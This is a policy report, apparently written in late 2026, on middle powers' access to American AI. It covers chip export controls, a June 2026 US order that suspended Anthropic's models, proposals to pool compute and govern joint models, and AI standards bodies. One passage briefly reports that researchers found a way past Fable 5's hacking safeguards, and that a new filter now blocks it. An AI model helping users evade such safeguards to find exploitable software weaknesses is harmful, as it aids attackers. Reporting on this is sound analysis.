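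The allies' leverage works more slowly. A Dutch ban on shipping lithography machines to the United States would leave every American data centre running and take months or years to hold back new chip factories. Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise middle powers to find a place in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. That might deter a long embargo, but the cut-off of June 2026 lasted 18 days.

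### Two rules on chips

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions. The rule put 18 close partners in a top tier with few limits, and China and other embargoed countries in a bottom tier that could buy almost none of the chips. All other countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 members, were in a middle tier.

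The rule put Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, in the middle tier. Each could have imported only about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, unless buyers got special approval or the government signed an agreement with Washington. By comparison, Huawei's Horinger site alone has the equivalent of 81,000. The rule also split the EU's single market, since a company could have built freely in Germany but faced a chip quota in Poland.

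BIS announced in May 2025, shortly before most exporters had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry as well as from partners and allies, so the allies' complaints may have mattered mainly because American chip companies shared them. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Greenberg Traurig explains that BIS had moved some older licence requirements for Chinese-owned companies into the same framework, and exporters could not easily tell which of those requirements still applied.

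On 16 November 2026, BIS filed a document that removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced the remote access rule on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, names Megaspeed of Singapore as a company suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers.

The licence requirement applies once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger's computing power. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

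The rule addresses a real loophole, since rented chips are the largest source of China's compute, by ChinaTalk's estimate. But its exemption for American-owned buyers puts a Japanese-owned data centre in Malaysia at a disadvantage to an American-owned one there. The rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

### Tariffs and digital rules

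The United States has also put trade pressure on the partners whose help it wants with chips. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on almost every trading partner, including 20% on the EU and 24% on Japan. Both later agreed to a rate of 15%. In a joint statement that August, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to work towards security requirements in line with American ones.

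The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not authorise them. Trump replaced them with a temporary tariff under a law that limits it to 150 days unless Congress extends it. Governments that had made concessions in return for a settled rate could no longer be sure what rate their exporters would face.

A month before the ruling, Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over his demand for Greenland, then dropped the threat within a week. The Netherlands was one of the eight, although Washington needs Dutch cooperation on ASML more than it needs almost any other ally's help.

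In August 2025 Trump also threatened to raise tariffs and limit chip exports to countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. The EU kept its laws, and that December it fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million. The United States then barred a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation from entering the country. Neither side had given way by July 2026, when they were trying to restart their technology dialogue.

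Britain had a similar experience with its Technology Prosperity Deal. In December 2025, three months after the signing, the United States reportedly suspended the deal over both food standards and digital rules. Negotiators had revived only part of it by October 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic offered its most capable model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to vetted organisations that use it to find and fix software weaknesses under Project Glasswing. By early June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos, and Anthropic had just extended it to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

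| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders it to bar all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department clears Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved customers |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
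| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order to block foreign access to its top models arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models.

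The letter cited national security without giving details. Officials worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, because Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify weaknesses in software. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also reports a fear that a China-linked group might exploit the flaw, but attributes this to anonymous sources.

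Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. The company had a commercial interest in that result. It also reported that US government testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. That claim is harder to dismiss because the testers could have contradicted it.

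Foreign observers had reason to wonder whether security was the only motive, because in March the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Allies can do little to protect themselves from such disputes between an American company and the US government.

Anthropic negotiated the end of the controls with the US government alone. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power for testing. A new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless requests. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release, but the order still applied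 to British users.

American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for partners abroad. The next day it announced that access had returned, but did not mention those partners separately. The EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos in July.

The government gave Anthropic an order but made a request of OpenAI, and it later lifted both restrictions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment. A private request is even harder for an ally to plan around than an export rule, because it has no text to read and no official end date.

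### What the allies said and spent

The order came three days before the G7 summit in Évian. President Macron called it "strictly nationalist" but said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models (Newsday, 2026). The policy researcher Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, was more diplomatic, praising American efforts to make AI firms act responsibly and saying that both sides would benefit if the EU used the best models, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

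National politicians were blunter. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a British MP who complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed his own country for putting safety rules ahead of building AI. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that the South Korean broadcaster SBS asked in a headline whether the United States saw its allies as enemies.

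New spending is harder to find. Macron promised more money for French AI companies. The EU's technology sovereignty package is much larger, with a target of €422 billion over ten years, but the Commission published it on 3 June, nine days before the order, and had not settled how to pay for it. The package would require only about 10% of public cloud contracts to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. A German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, but it would take years to produce a competitive model this way.

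The allies did not leave either. On 25 June, while Europeans still had no access to Fable 5, the European Commission, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica.

### Was Washington justified?

The best defence of the June order is that it was a security measure. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. If officials thought that criminals or Chinese hackers might soon get those abilities through Fable 5, waiting to consult fifteen governments would have been reckless.

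The order based access on nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while an Estonian engineer protecting a power station lost Mythos 5. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have found the same weaknesses with a Chinese model. A short suspension of Fable 5 for everyone, with an exception for vetted defenders at home and abroad, would have suited the stated danger better.

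Defenders of American policy can also point out that American companies built these models with American investors' money, and that no foreign customer has a right to them. But the companies trained them on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines and Korean memory. The United States already claims authority over foreign machines that contain American technology, and the MATCH Act would extend that claim, so it would be inconsistent to tell the Dutch that they have no legitimate interest in American products.

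The criticism that allies have invested too little is fair, especially in Europe, which buys more than 80% of its technology from outside the EU. But allies can't fix their lack of computing power if Washington limits how many American chips they can buy, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done for much of Europe.

How much a cut-off damages trust depends on the user. Suppose an American model is worth €100 million a year to a European bank and the best alternative is worth €90 million. If the bank switches to the alternative during an 18-day cut-off, it loses about €0.5 million. One such cut-off a year would justify keeping the alternative ready, but not giving up a €10 million advantage. For an agency that defends a power grid, the damage from a single attack during those 18 days might outweigh years of benefit from using the American model.

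That helps explain why allies complained so loudly but stayed. The damage is more likely to appear in their choice of backup models. Many will want an open-weight model, which they can download and run themselves, because nobody can switch it off from abroad. China releases some of the best open-weight models, which Axios considered rivals to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Members of a coalition meant to keep a lead over China would then have a reason to install Chinese models.

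### The assurances allies want

At Évian the leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to leading American models to strengthen their cyber defences (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment, and expected progress within weeks. At the leaders' lunch with AI executives, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set rules, and Canada supported them, but the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

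Tiered access now exists in practice, but without the guarantee. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it again limited the model to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The company chooses the partners, and the US government can still overrule it.

Allies have made less progress on advance notice. European and Emirati officials have asked for a say in export controls before they take effect, but they got only three days' notice of the remote access rule. Promising 30 days' notice of changes to chip rules, except in emergencies, would be a small burden on Washington. That promise would not have helped in June, because the government would have invoked the emergency exception.

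Contracts offer limited protection, since a company can't lawfully honour a contract if an export order forbids it. A customer could still negotiate a refund, a copy of its data and help moving to another model. Storing a copy of the model's weights in an allied data centre would protect the customer better, but developers would resist because the copy would give thieves another target.

An exemption written into American export rules would be the most durable assurance. Under AUKUS, approved companies in Australia and Britain can now receive many American military technologies without a licence. A similar exemption could cover allied agencies and companies that use models such as Mythos for defence. The American government could still cancel it, but only by changing a published rule. Even a narrower promise to restore access for allied defenders on the same day as for American ones would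 have helped on 26 June.

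## Pooling computing power and building models jointly

An ally that fears another sudden loss of American models could try to build its own. A frontier model costs too much for most allies to attempt alone, so officials and researchers have proposed sharing the expense, often under the name "CERN for AI". People use that name for four different projects:

- **Shared computing time.** Governments buy a supercomputer together, and researchers apply to use it.
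- **A jointly owned data centre.** The partners own the chips and sell capacity to companies that train or run their own models.
- **A joint frontier model.** One laboratory, with pooled money and staff, trains a model that belongs to all the members.
- **A joint project with the United States.** The Americans bring most of the chips and know-how, and would expect most of the votes.

In February 2025, the European Commission compared its planned AI "gigafactories" to CERN. But the gigafactories are data centres that will sell computing time, and they won't develop their own model.

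### What Europe already shares

The EU, its member states and several neighbours, including Britain, buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The EU paid half the cost of LUMI, in Finland, for example, and allocates half its computing time, while the countries that paid the rest share the other half in proportion to their contributions. JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful systems, and a second European machine of its class is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

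In 2024 EuroHPC began turning these machines into "AI factories", which combine computing power with data and expert help. EUbusiness' *Boost for Europe's AI developers with 'AI Factories' call for proposals* (2024) lists start-ups, industry and researchers among the intended users. The EU now has 19, according to Verdict. They suit a university experiment or a small company's model, but many users have to share each machine.

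### The gigafactories

The gigafactories would be much larger. EuroHPC JU (2026) plans to select up to seven in early 2027 and wants them running within 18 months. The Commission expects each to cost at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

| Source of money | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1 billion | Committed |
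| EU, expansion | €4 billion | Depends on the budget after 2027 |
| Participating states | About €5 billion | Must at least match the EU; pledges incomplete |
| Private companies | At least €20 billion | Target |

Governments promise to buy computing time once a site opens, which gives the builders some guaranteed income to borrow against. They won't pay for construction, and the EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment.

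Projects like the one Portugal plans at Sines must start with at least 40,000 advanced processors and can get up to €200 million from the EU in the first phase, according to Agence Europe. At roughly €30,000 each, the processors would cost €1.2 billion, so the EU money would cover at most about 17% of that. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal has also offered up to €200 million. The private partners would have to earn the other €800 million, plus the cost of buildings and power, from their own customers.

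Companies submitted 76 proposals from 16 countries in an early round, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The formal tender opened on 30 July 2026, but by 22 October nobody had submitted an offer, and Brussels moved the November deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers means little on its own, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days.

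The next delay is more worrying. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that on 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for one group of projects to February 2027 to give member states time to commit money. The Nordic-Baltic bid would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, but the partners haven't yet chosen the Swedish site. France plans to contribute just €100 million to the programme, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*.

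The gigafactories will also depend on American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware, according to CDE Almería. The tender also lets large foreign cloud companies be main customers, and Open Future points out that their services may be exempt from a site's sovereignty conditions. A builder needs customers of that size to repay its loans, but each contract with them leaves less capacity for the European developers the programme is meant to help.

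If each of the 40,000 processors matched Nvidia's B200, a site would open with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, about an eleventh of what Colossus 2 already has.

### What other middle powers have agreed

Middle powers are states with real technical or economic weight that can't match the United States or China on their own. No group of them has agreed to build a frontier model. Canada and Germany's Sovereign Technology Alliance is only a declaration of intent, and the larger commitments are national. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, has 44 investors and plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). It aims to have its main robotics model ready around fiscal year 2030.

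Brookings suggests that a few governments and companies start a joint project around Noetra. Japan would supply robotics, South Korea would supply memory chips, and Europe would provide money and customers. The project would concentrate on power grids, hospitals, railways and similar systems, where buyers care about who controls the software as well as what it costs. This is more realistic than building a general-purpose rival to American models, but it would not replace those models if the US government withheld them.

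### Three models of joint ownership

CERN's members pay according to national income, and each has one vote. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. These rules suit particle physics, but a laboratory that published the weights of a frontier model would make them available to China too. If it kept them secret, it would need security clearances and rules on who could use the model. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European CERN for AI in January 2025 and put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, whereas CERN spends roughly $1.5 billion a year.

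In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single advanced AI laboratory for the world. Its signatories would ban all other advanced AI development, fund the consortium together, keep it highly secure and share the benefits fairly. Companies could still make narrow AI systems. The main difficulty is getting governments to agree, which the proposal does not address. The ban would work only if the United States and China both enforced it on their own companies, and no group of middle powers could force them to.

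Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, offers a model for an AI project led by the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) examined it in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Members invested in the system and voted in proportion to their shares. The American company Comsat started with about 61% and managed the satellites, but for major decisions it needed the support of partners holding at least another 12.5%. Members later capped each member's vote at 40%.

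The United States had a strong reason to share control of Intelsat, because a transatlantic call by satellite needs a ground station at each end. An American AI company can train a model without a foreign partner's permission if it can get the chips. The United States therefore has less reason to share control of a joint AI project, except with countries that make those chips or the machines used to produce them.

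Brookings proposes giving rights to shared computers and intellectual property to members that contribute money, technology, energy, data or orders. Major decisions would need a supermajority, and professionals would make the technical decisions. Members could still work with American or Chinese firms, but they couldn't divert shared assets. Brookings also wants one organisation to be responsible for delivering a product. Airbus had that responsibility, along with capital and firm orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative, had a standards association and little money, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

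### Five states and one gigawatt

Suppose Germany, Japan, Britain, France and Canada build a one-gigawatt AI data centre, about the size of Colossus 2. Most industry estimates put the price between $40 billion and $60 billion, and chips and servers account for more than half. The table divides $50 billion by approximate GDP in 2025.

| State | GDP | Share of cost and votes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
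| Germany | $5.0 trillion | 26% | $13.2 billion |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | 23% | $11.3 billion |
| Britain | $4.0 trillion | 21% | $10.5 billion |
| France | $3.4 trillion | 18% | $8.9 billion |
| Canada | $2.3 trillion | 12% | $6.1 billion |

The total is about 0.26% of the five countries' annual output, but far more than they have promised. France's €100 million for the gigafactories would cover just over 1% of its payment. The C$2 billion that Canada promised for AI computing in 2024 would cover about a quarter. Germany's payment alone would exceed the €10 billion of public money planned for all seven gigafactories.

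A joint frontier model would cost more, because the partners would also need researchers, data and new chips every year or two. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies, according to Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026. Leicht thinks the G7 without the United States could afford that but probably won't do it. Finance ministries would be borrowing for a speculative project with no business case, and Washington could pressure them to stop.

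If votes are proportional to payments and major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, none of the five states can block a decision alone. Britain and France can block one together, and so can Germany with any one of the others. If the United States joined on the same terms, it would have about 62% of the votes, almost exactly Comsat's early share of Intelsat. The other five could not pass any decision without American consent, so they would be paying for a model they might still lose.

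Votes also matter less if one country has the only copy of the weights. The partners could encrypt them and split the key into five parts, any three of which would unlock the model. No single government could then use a stolen copy. But the country hosting the servers could still turn them off, so the partners would need a working copy in at least two countries.

### Delay and the size of a training run

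A gigawatt data center ordered today might take two years to build. If the leading capacity doubles every nine months, it will grow about sixfold (2^(24/9)) in that time, so a site planned to match today's largest would open with about a sixth of the leader's computing power. If capacity doubles every seven months, as Epoch AI found for the largest single site, the new site would have about an eleventh.

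The partners could reduce this gap by ordering the chips last. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, the same budget will buy about twice as much after two years, and the leader will be ahead by a factor of three rather than six. The partners would have to commit the money at the start, though, because suppliers won't reserve chips for a project that still needs approval from five parliaments.

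The size of the site may matter less than these figures suggest. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that.

| Machine | Approximate time for 10²⁶ operations |
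|---|---|
| JUPITER, with about 24,000 processors | 4 months |
| A gigafactory opening with 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 month |
| A one-gigawatt site like Colossus 2 | 2 to 3 days |

Europe therefore already has a machine that could do such a run, if its other users gave it up for four months. But developers run many experiments before they know what to train, and Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. The people who know the best methods mostly work for American companies. A joint laboratory might therefore need less money for its final training run than Leicht's estimate implies, but it would have more trouble hiring people who know those methods.

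### Other strategies for middle powers

Middle powers could instead control a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, adopt AI quickly or secure access to American models. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches, including specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with a superpower.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the leverage from a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future they consider. The Netherlands and South Korea already have it, but Canada can't build a company like ASML in a few years. Reed adds that the United States would have an incentive to make the missing goods at home.

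Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes that Britain and Canada work together on this. Adoption brings benefits soonest, but it makes being cut off from frontier AI later more damaging.

Forethought, a research group, hopes that wide adoption would also make AI companies reluctant to cut off their customers. That reluctance would give little protection against a government order like the one in June 2026. Forethought's proposal that countries host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access offers stronger protection, because the host would control the site and its electricity. Chatham House's case for aligning with a superpower is that it provides the best technology quickly and cheaply, but the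 junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

The best choice depends partly on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors describe four scenarios, based on the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. The last column below applies the cost and delay estimates above and is not their advice.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Best use of shared money |
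|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Supply-chain leverage, since a joint model would probably arrive too late |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A joint model, if the terms of access are poor |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Data centres for open-weight models, and rapid adoption |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adoption and shared research time |

### When pooling is the best choice

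A joint frontier model would insure against losing access to American models, so its value depends on how likely a long cut-off is and how much that cut-off would cost. Leicht's estimate of the joint model's cost comes to $125 billion a year. The G7 countries other than the United States have a combined GDP of about $21.5 trillion. If AI added 5% to that and free alternatives preserved four-fifths of the gain, losing American models for a year would cost $215 billion. The joint model would then be worth its cost only if the chance of losing them in any given year were above 58%. If AI added 30% and the alternatives preserved only half the gain, the loss would be $3.2 trillion, and a 4% chance would be enough. Both calculations favor the joint model because they assume it would be as good as the American ones.

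Pooling for a frontier model therefore makes sense if the gap is large, American access is unreliable and progress is slow enough for the partners to catch up. The partners would also need to fund the whole project, hire experienced researchers and secure their chips before Washington could object. Brookings says the United States might threaten to impose licence conditions on processors. It also notes that the State Department's draft letter to partners rejects "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, so Washington could use the same argument against a project among allies.

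A shared data centre has a much lower threshold. In normal years it could sell computing time to researchers and companies. During a cut-off it could give priority to hospitals, power grids and cyber defenders, running open-weight models that the partners had already tested. Governments could supply much of the demand. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, according to Brookings, so 1% would be twice the public money planned for the gigafactories. The five states could begin by reserving part of one gigafactory for this purpose, with a contract that specifies who gets priority and a yearly test in which every partner switches to the backup model.

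## Setting technical standards and tests together

Partners that share a backup model or buy AI from one another have to agree on what the software must do and how to test it. They can write this into a technical standard, a document that sets common terms, requirements or methods of measurement. Standards define NATO's data formats, for example, and the shapes of electrical plugs. Experts from companies, universities and public agencies write most standards, which are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them.

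Customers can require certification without legislation. If a hospital makes a certificate a condition of its tender, a software company without one can't win the contract.

EU law gives standards more force. Since 1985 the EU has written general requirements for many products into law and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. The Commission checks whether a standard reflects the law and, if so, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so regulators assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless they find evidence otherwise. A company may instead prove compliance in its own way, but that is riskier.

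World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country can therefore adopt into law a standard it did not help draft.

### How SC 42 makes a standard

The main worldwide forum for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, two organisations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), 49 countries are voting members and another 26 observe. More than 800 experts take part. Each country has one vote, and a draft goes through five stages:

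1. **Proposal.** Two-thirds of the members that vote must approve a new project, and at least five must supply experts.
2. **Working draft.** Those experts write the text and settle disputes by consensus. A country that sends many good engineers has more influence here than in the votes.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies send comments, often hundreds of them.
4. **Draft international standard.** At least two-thirds of the voting members that take part must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. A "no" without a technical reason doesn't count.
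5. **Publication.** Members vote once more if the text has changed in substance.

If all 49 voting members took part and nobody else did, a draft would need 33 votes in favour, and 13 countries could block it.

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known result of joint standard-setting, came out in December 2023 after about three years of work. It covers how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must write a policy, assess the risks and the effects on people, name those responsible and correct failures. Auditors then read its documents and interview its staff. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025.

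SC 42 published guidance on impact assessments in May 2025 and requirements for auditors that July, so the first companies were certified before there was a common standard for their auditors. A certificate is evidence that a company has a working process, but very little evidence that a particular model is safe.

### Does China dominate?

American officials and some researchers say that China dominates technical standards bodies or packs their votes. In SC 42 its formal role is small. The committee's business plan lists 19 leadership posts:

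| Country | Posts |
|---|---|
| United States | 4, including the chair |
| Ireland | 4 |
| Japan | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2 |
| China | 1 |
| Australia, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each |

The American chair serves until the end of 2027, and an American organisation, ANSI, runs the secretariat, according to ISO. China's one post, leading the working group on computing methods, matters because the group's projects include how to measure an AI system's performance. Across all subjects, China holds roughly a tenth of ISO's committee secretariats, fewer than Germany or the United States.

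The plan doesn't break down proposals or experts by country, so it can't show whether China is more influential at the drafting stage. The evidence is stronger in telecoms. Nikkei counted 830 Chinese technical documents on wired communications in 2019 at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. That was more than South Korea, the United States and Japan had combined. But Chinese local governments pay firms for leading work on international standards, which encourages weak proposals. ITU members also declined to take up Huawei's best-known proposal, a redesign of the internet's basic protocol.

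Vote packing is easier in standards bodies where companies vote. At 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards, Chinese firms backed a Huawei coding method for 5G in 2016. Lenovo later faced fierce criticism in China for supporting an American rival's method in an earlier round. That criticism is good evidence that Chinese firms faced pressure to vote together, though 3GPP adopted both methods for different parts of the signal.

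Sending more companies to SC 42 doesn't give a country more votes, so China would have to win over other governments. About a third of the members are developing countries. If that share also holds among voting members, and all the developing countries sided with China, they would have about 16 votes, enough to block a draft but only half the number needed to pass one. There is little sign of such a bloc. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records 34 decisions, which members passed unanimously unless otherwise noted. Many such decisions are procedural, and experts settle most arguments earlier, so unanimity doesn't rule out Chinese influence on the drafts. But it does make packed votes an unlikely explanation for what the committee publishes.

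### The G7's faster route

Democracies can also agree on a code of conduct among themselves. The G7 launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 and had a code for developers of advanced AI by the end of October. The code's 11 actions include testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting on their limits. About 50 other countries later joined a group that supports the process.

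The G7's code of conduct for AI developers is voluntary, so the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, set up a reporting scheme in February 2025. Companies answer the same questions about how they find risks, secure their models and govern themselves. That April, the OECD published answers from twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Readers can see which of them say they use outside testers. But nobody checks the answers, and a company that declines to report faces no penalty.

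The process took five months instead of three years because it left out most of the detail. The OECD has since taken a project of its own to SC 42, which is also working on a common format for reporting AI incidents. This looks like a good division of labour, with a small group agreeing on the aim and the larger committee working out the measurements.

### Europe's late standards

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or police investigations. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply the technical detail.

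| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| Spring 2025 | It moves the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties are due to start |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| July 2026 | They publish the first standard, EN 18286, and the EU postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |
| December 2027 | New start date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
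| August 2028 | New start date for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat, attributes the delay to technical difficulty, the time needed for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, also describes heated disputes over working methods and participation rules.

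The emergency measures put a small group of experts in charge of finishing the six most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the public consultation on a draft goes well, members can skip the final vote and save their comments for the next edition. That saves months but means publishing a standard with faults members have already pointed out.

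EN 18286 covers only quality management, one of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, about a year and a half after the original deadline for the full set of standards. In July, the drafts on risk management, human oversight, bias, data and cybersecurity were still unfinished, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

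Because the standards were late, the EU postponed some of the AI Act's deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason complying had become a heavier burden than expected. The postponement for stand-alone systems is 16 months, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on schedule in August 2026.

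Speed has also made the process harder for outsiders to follow. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that 55% of the European committee's members came from companies or consultancies. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Experts in the technology mostly work for companies, so it is hard to keep company employees off the committee. But the standards have legal effect, so the public has a strong case for knowing who wrote them.

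### What Europe and the United States want from standards

Europe could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001. In May 2024, however, the EU's AI Office indicated that it did not fully match the AI Act, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The worldwide standard lets a company manage AI in line with its own objectives. The AI Act requires it to protect other people's health, safety and rights, whatever its objectives are. The same split runs through several subjects:

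| Subject | Worldwide text | European text |
|---|---|---|
| Managing AI | ISO/IEC 42001, published 2023 | EN 18286, published 2026 |
| Keeping logs | ISO/IEC 24970, draft in July 2026 | prEN 18229-1, draft in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | ISO/IEC 42105, draft in July 2026 | prEN 18229-3, draft in July 2026 |
| Checking compliance | ISO/IEC 42007, draft in July 2026 | prEN 18285, draft in July 2026 |

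The United States treats a standard as something industry writes to make products easier to compare and sell, while the EU treats it as the last stage of lawmaking. In 2022 the EU decided that only national standards bodies could make the key decisions on standards the Commission requests. This reduced the formal power of foreign companies, though American firms can still send experts through their European subsidiaries.

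American policy has moved further from the European view since 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House criticised vague codes of conduct and burdensome rules from international bodies, including the G7 and the OECD. It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

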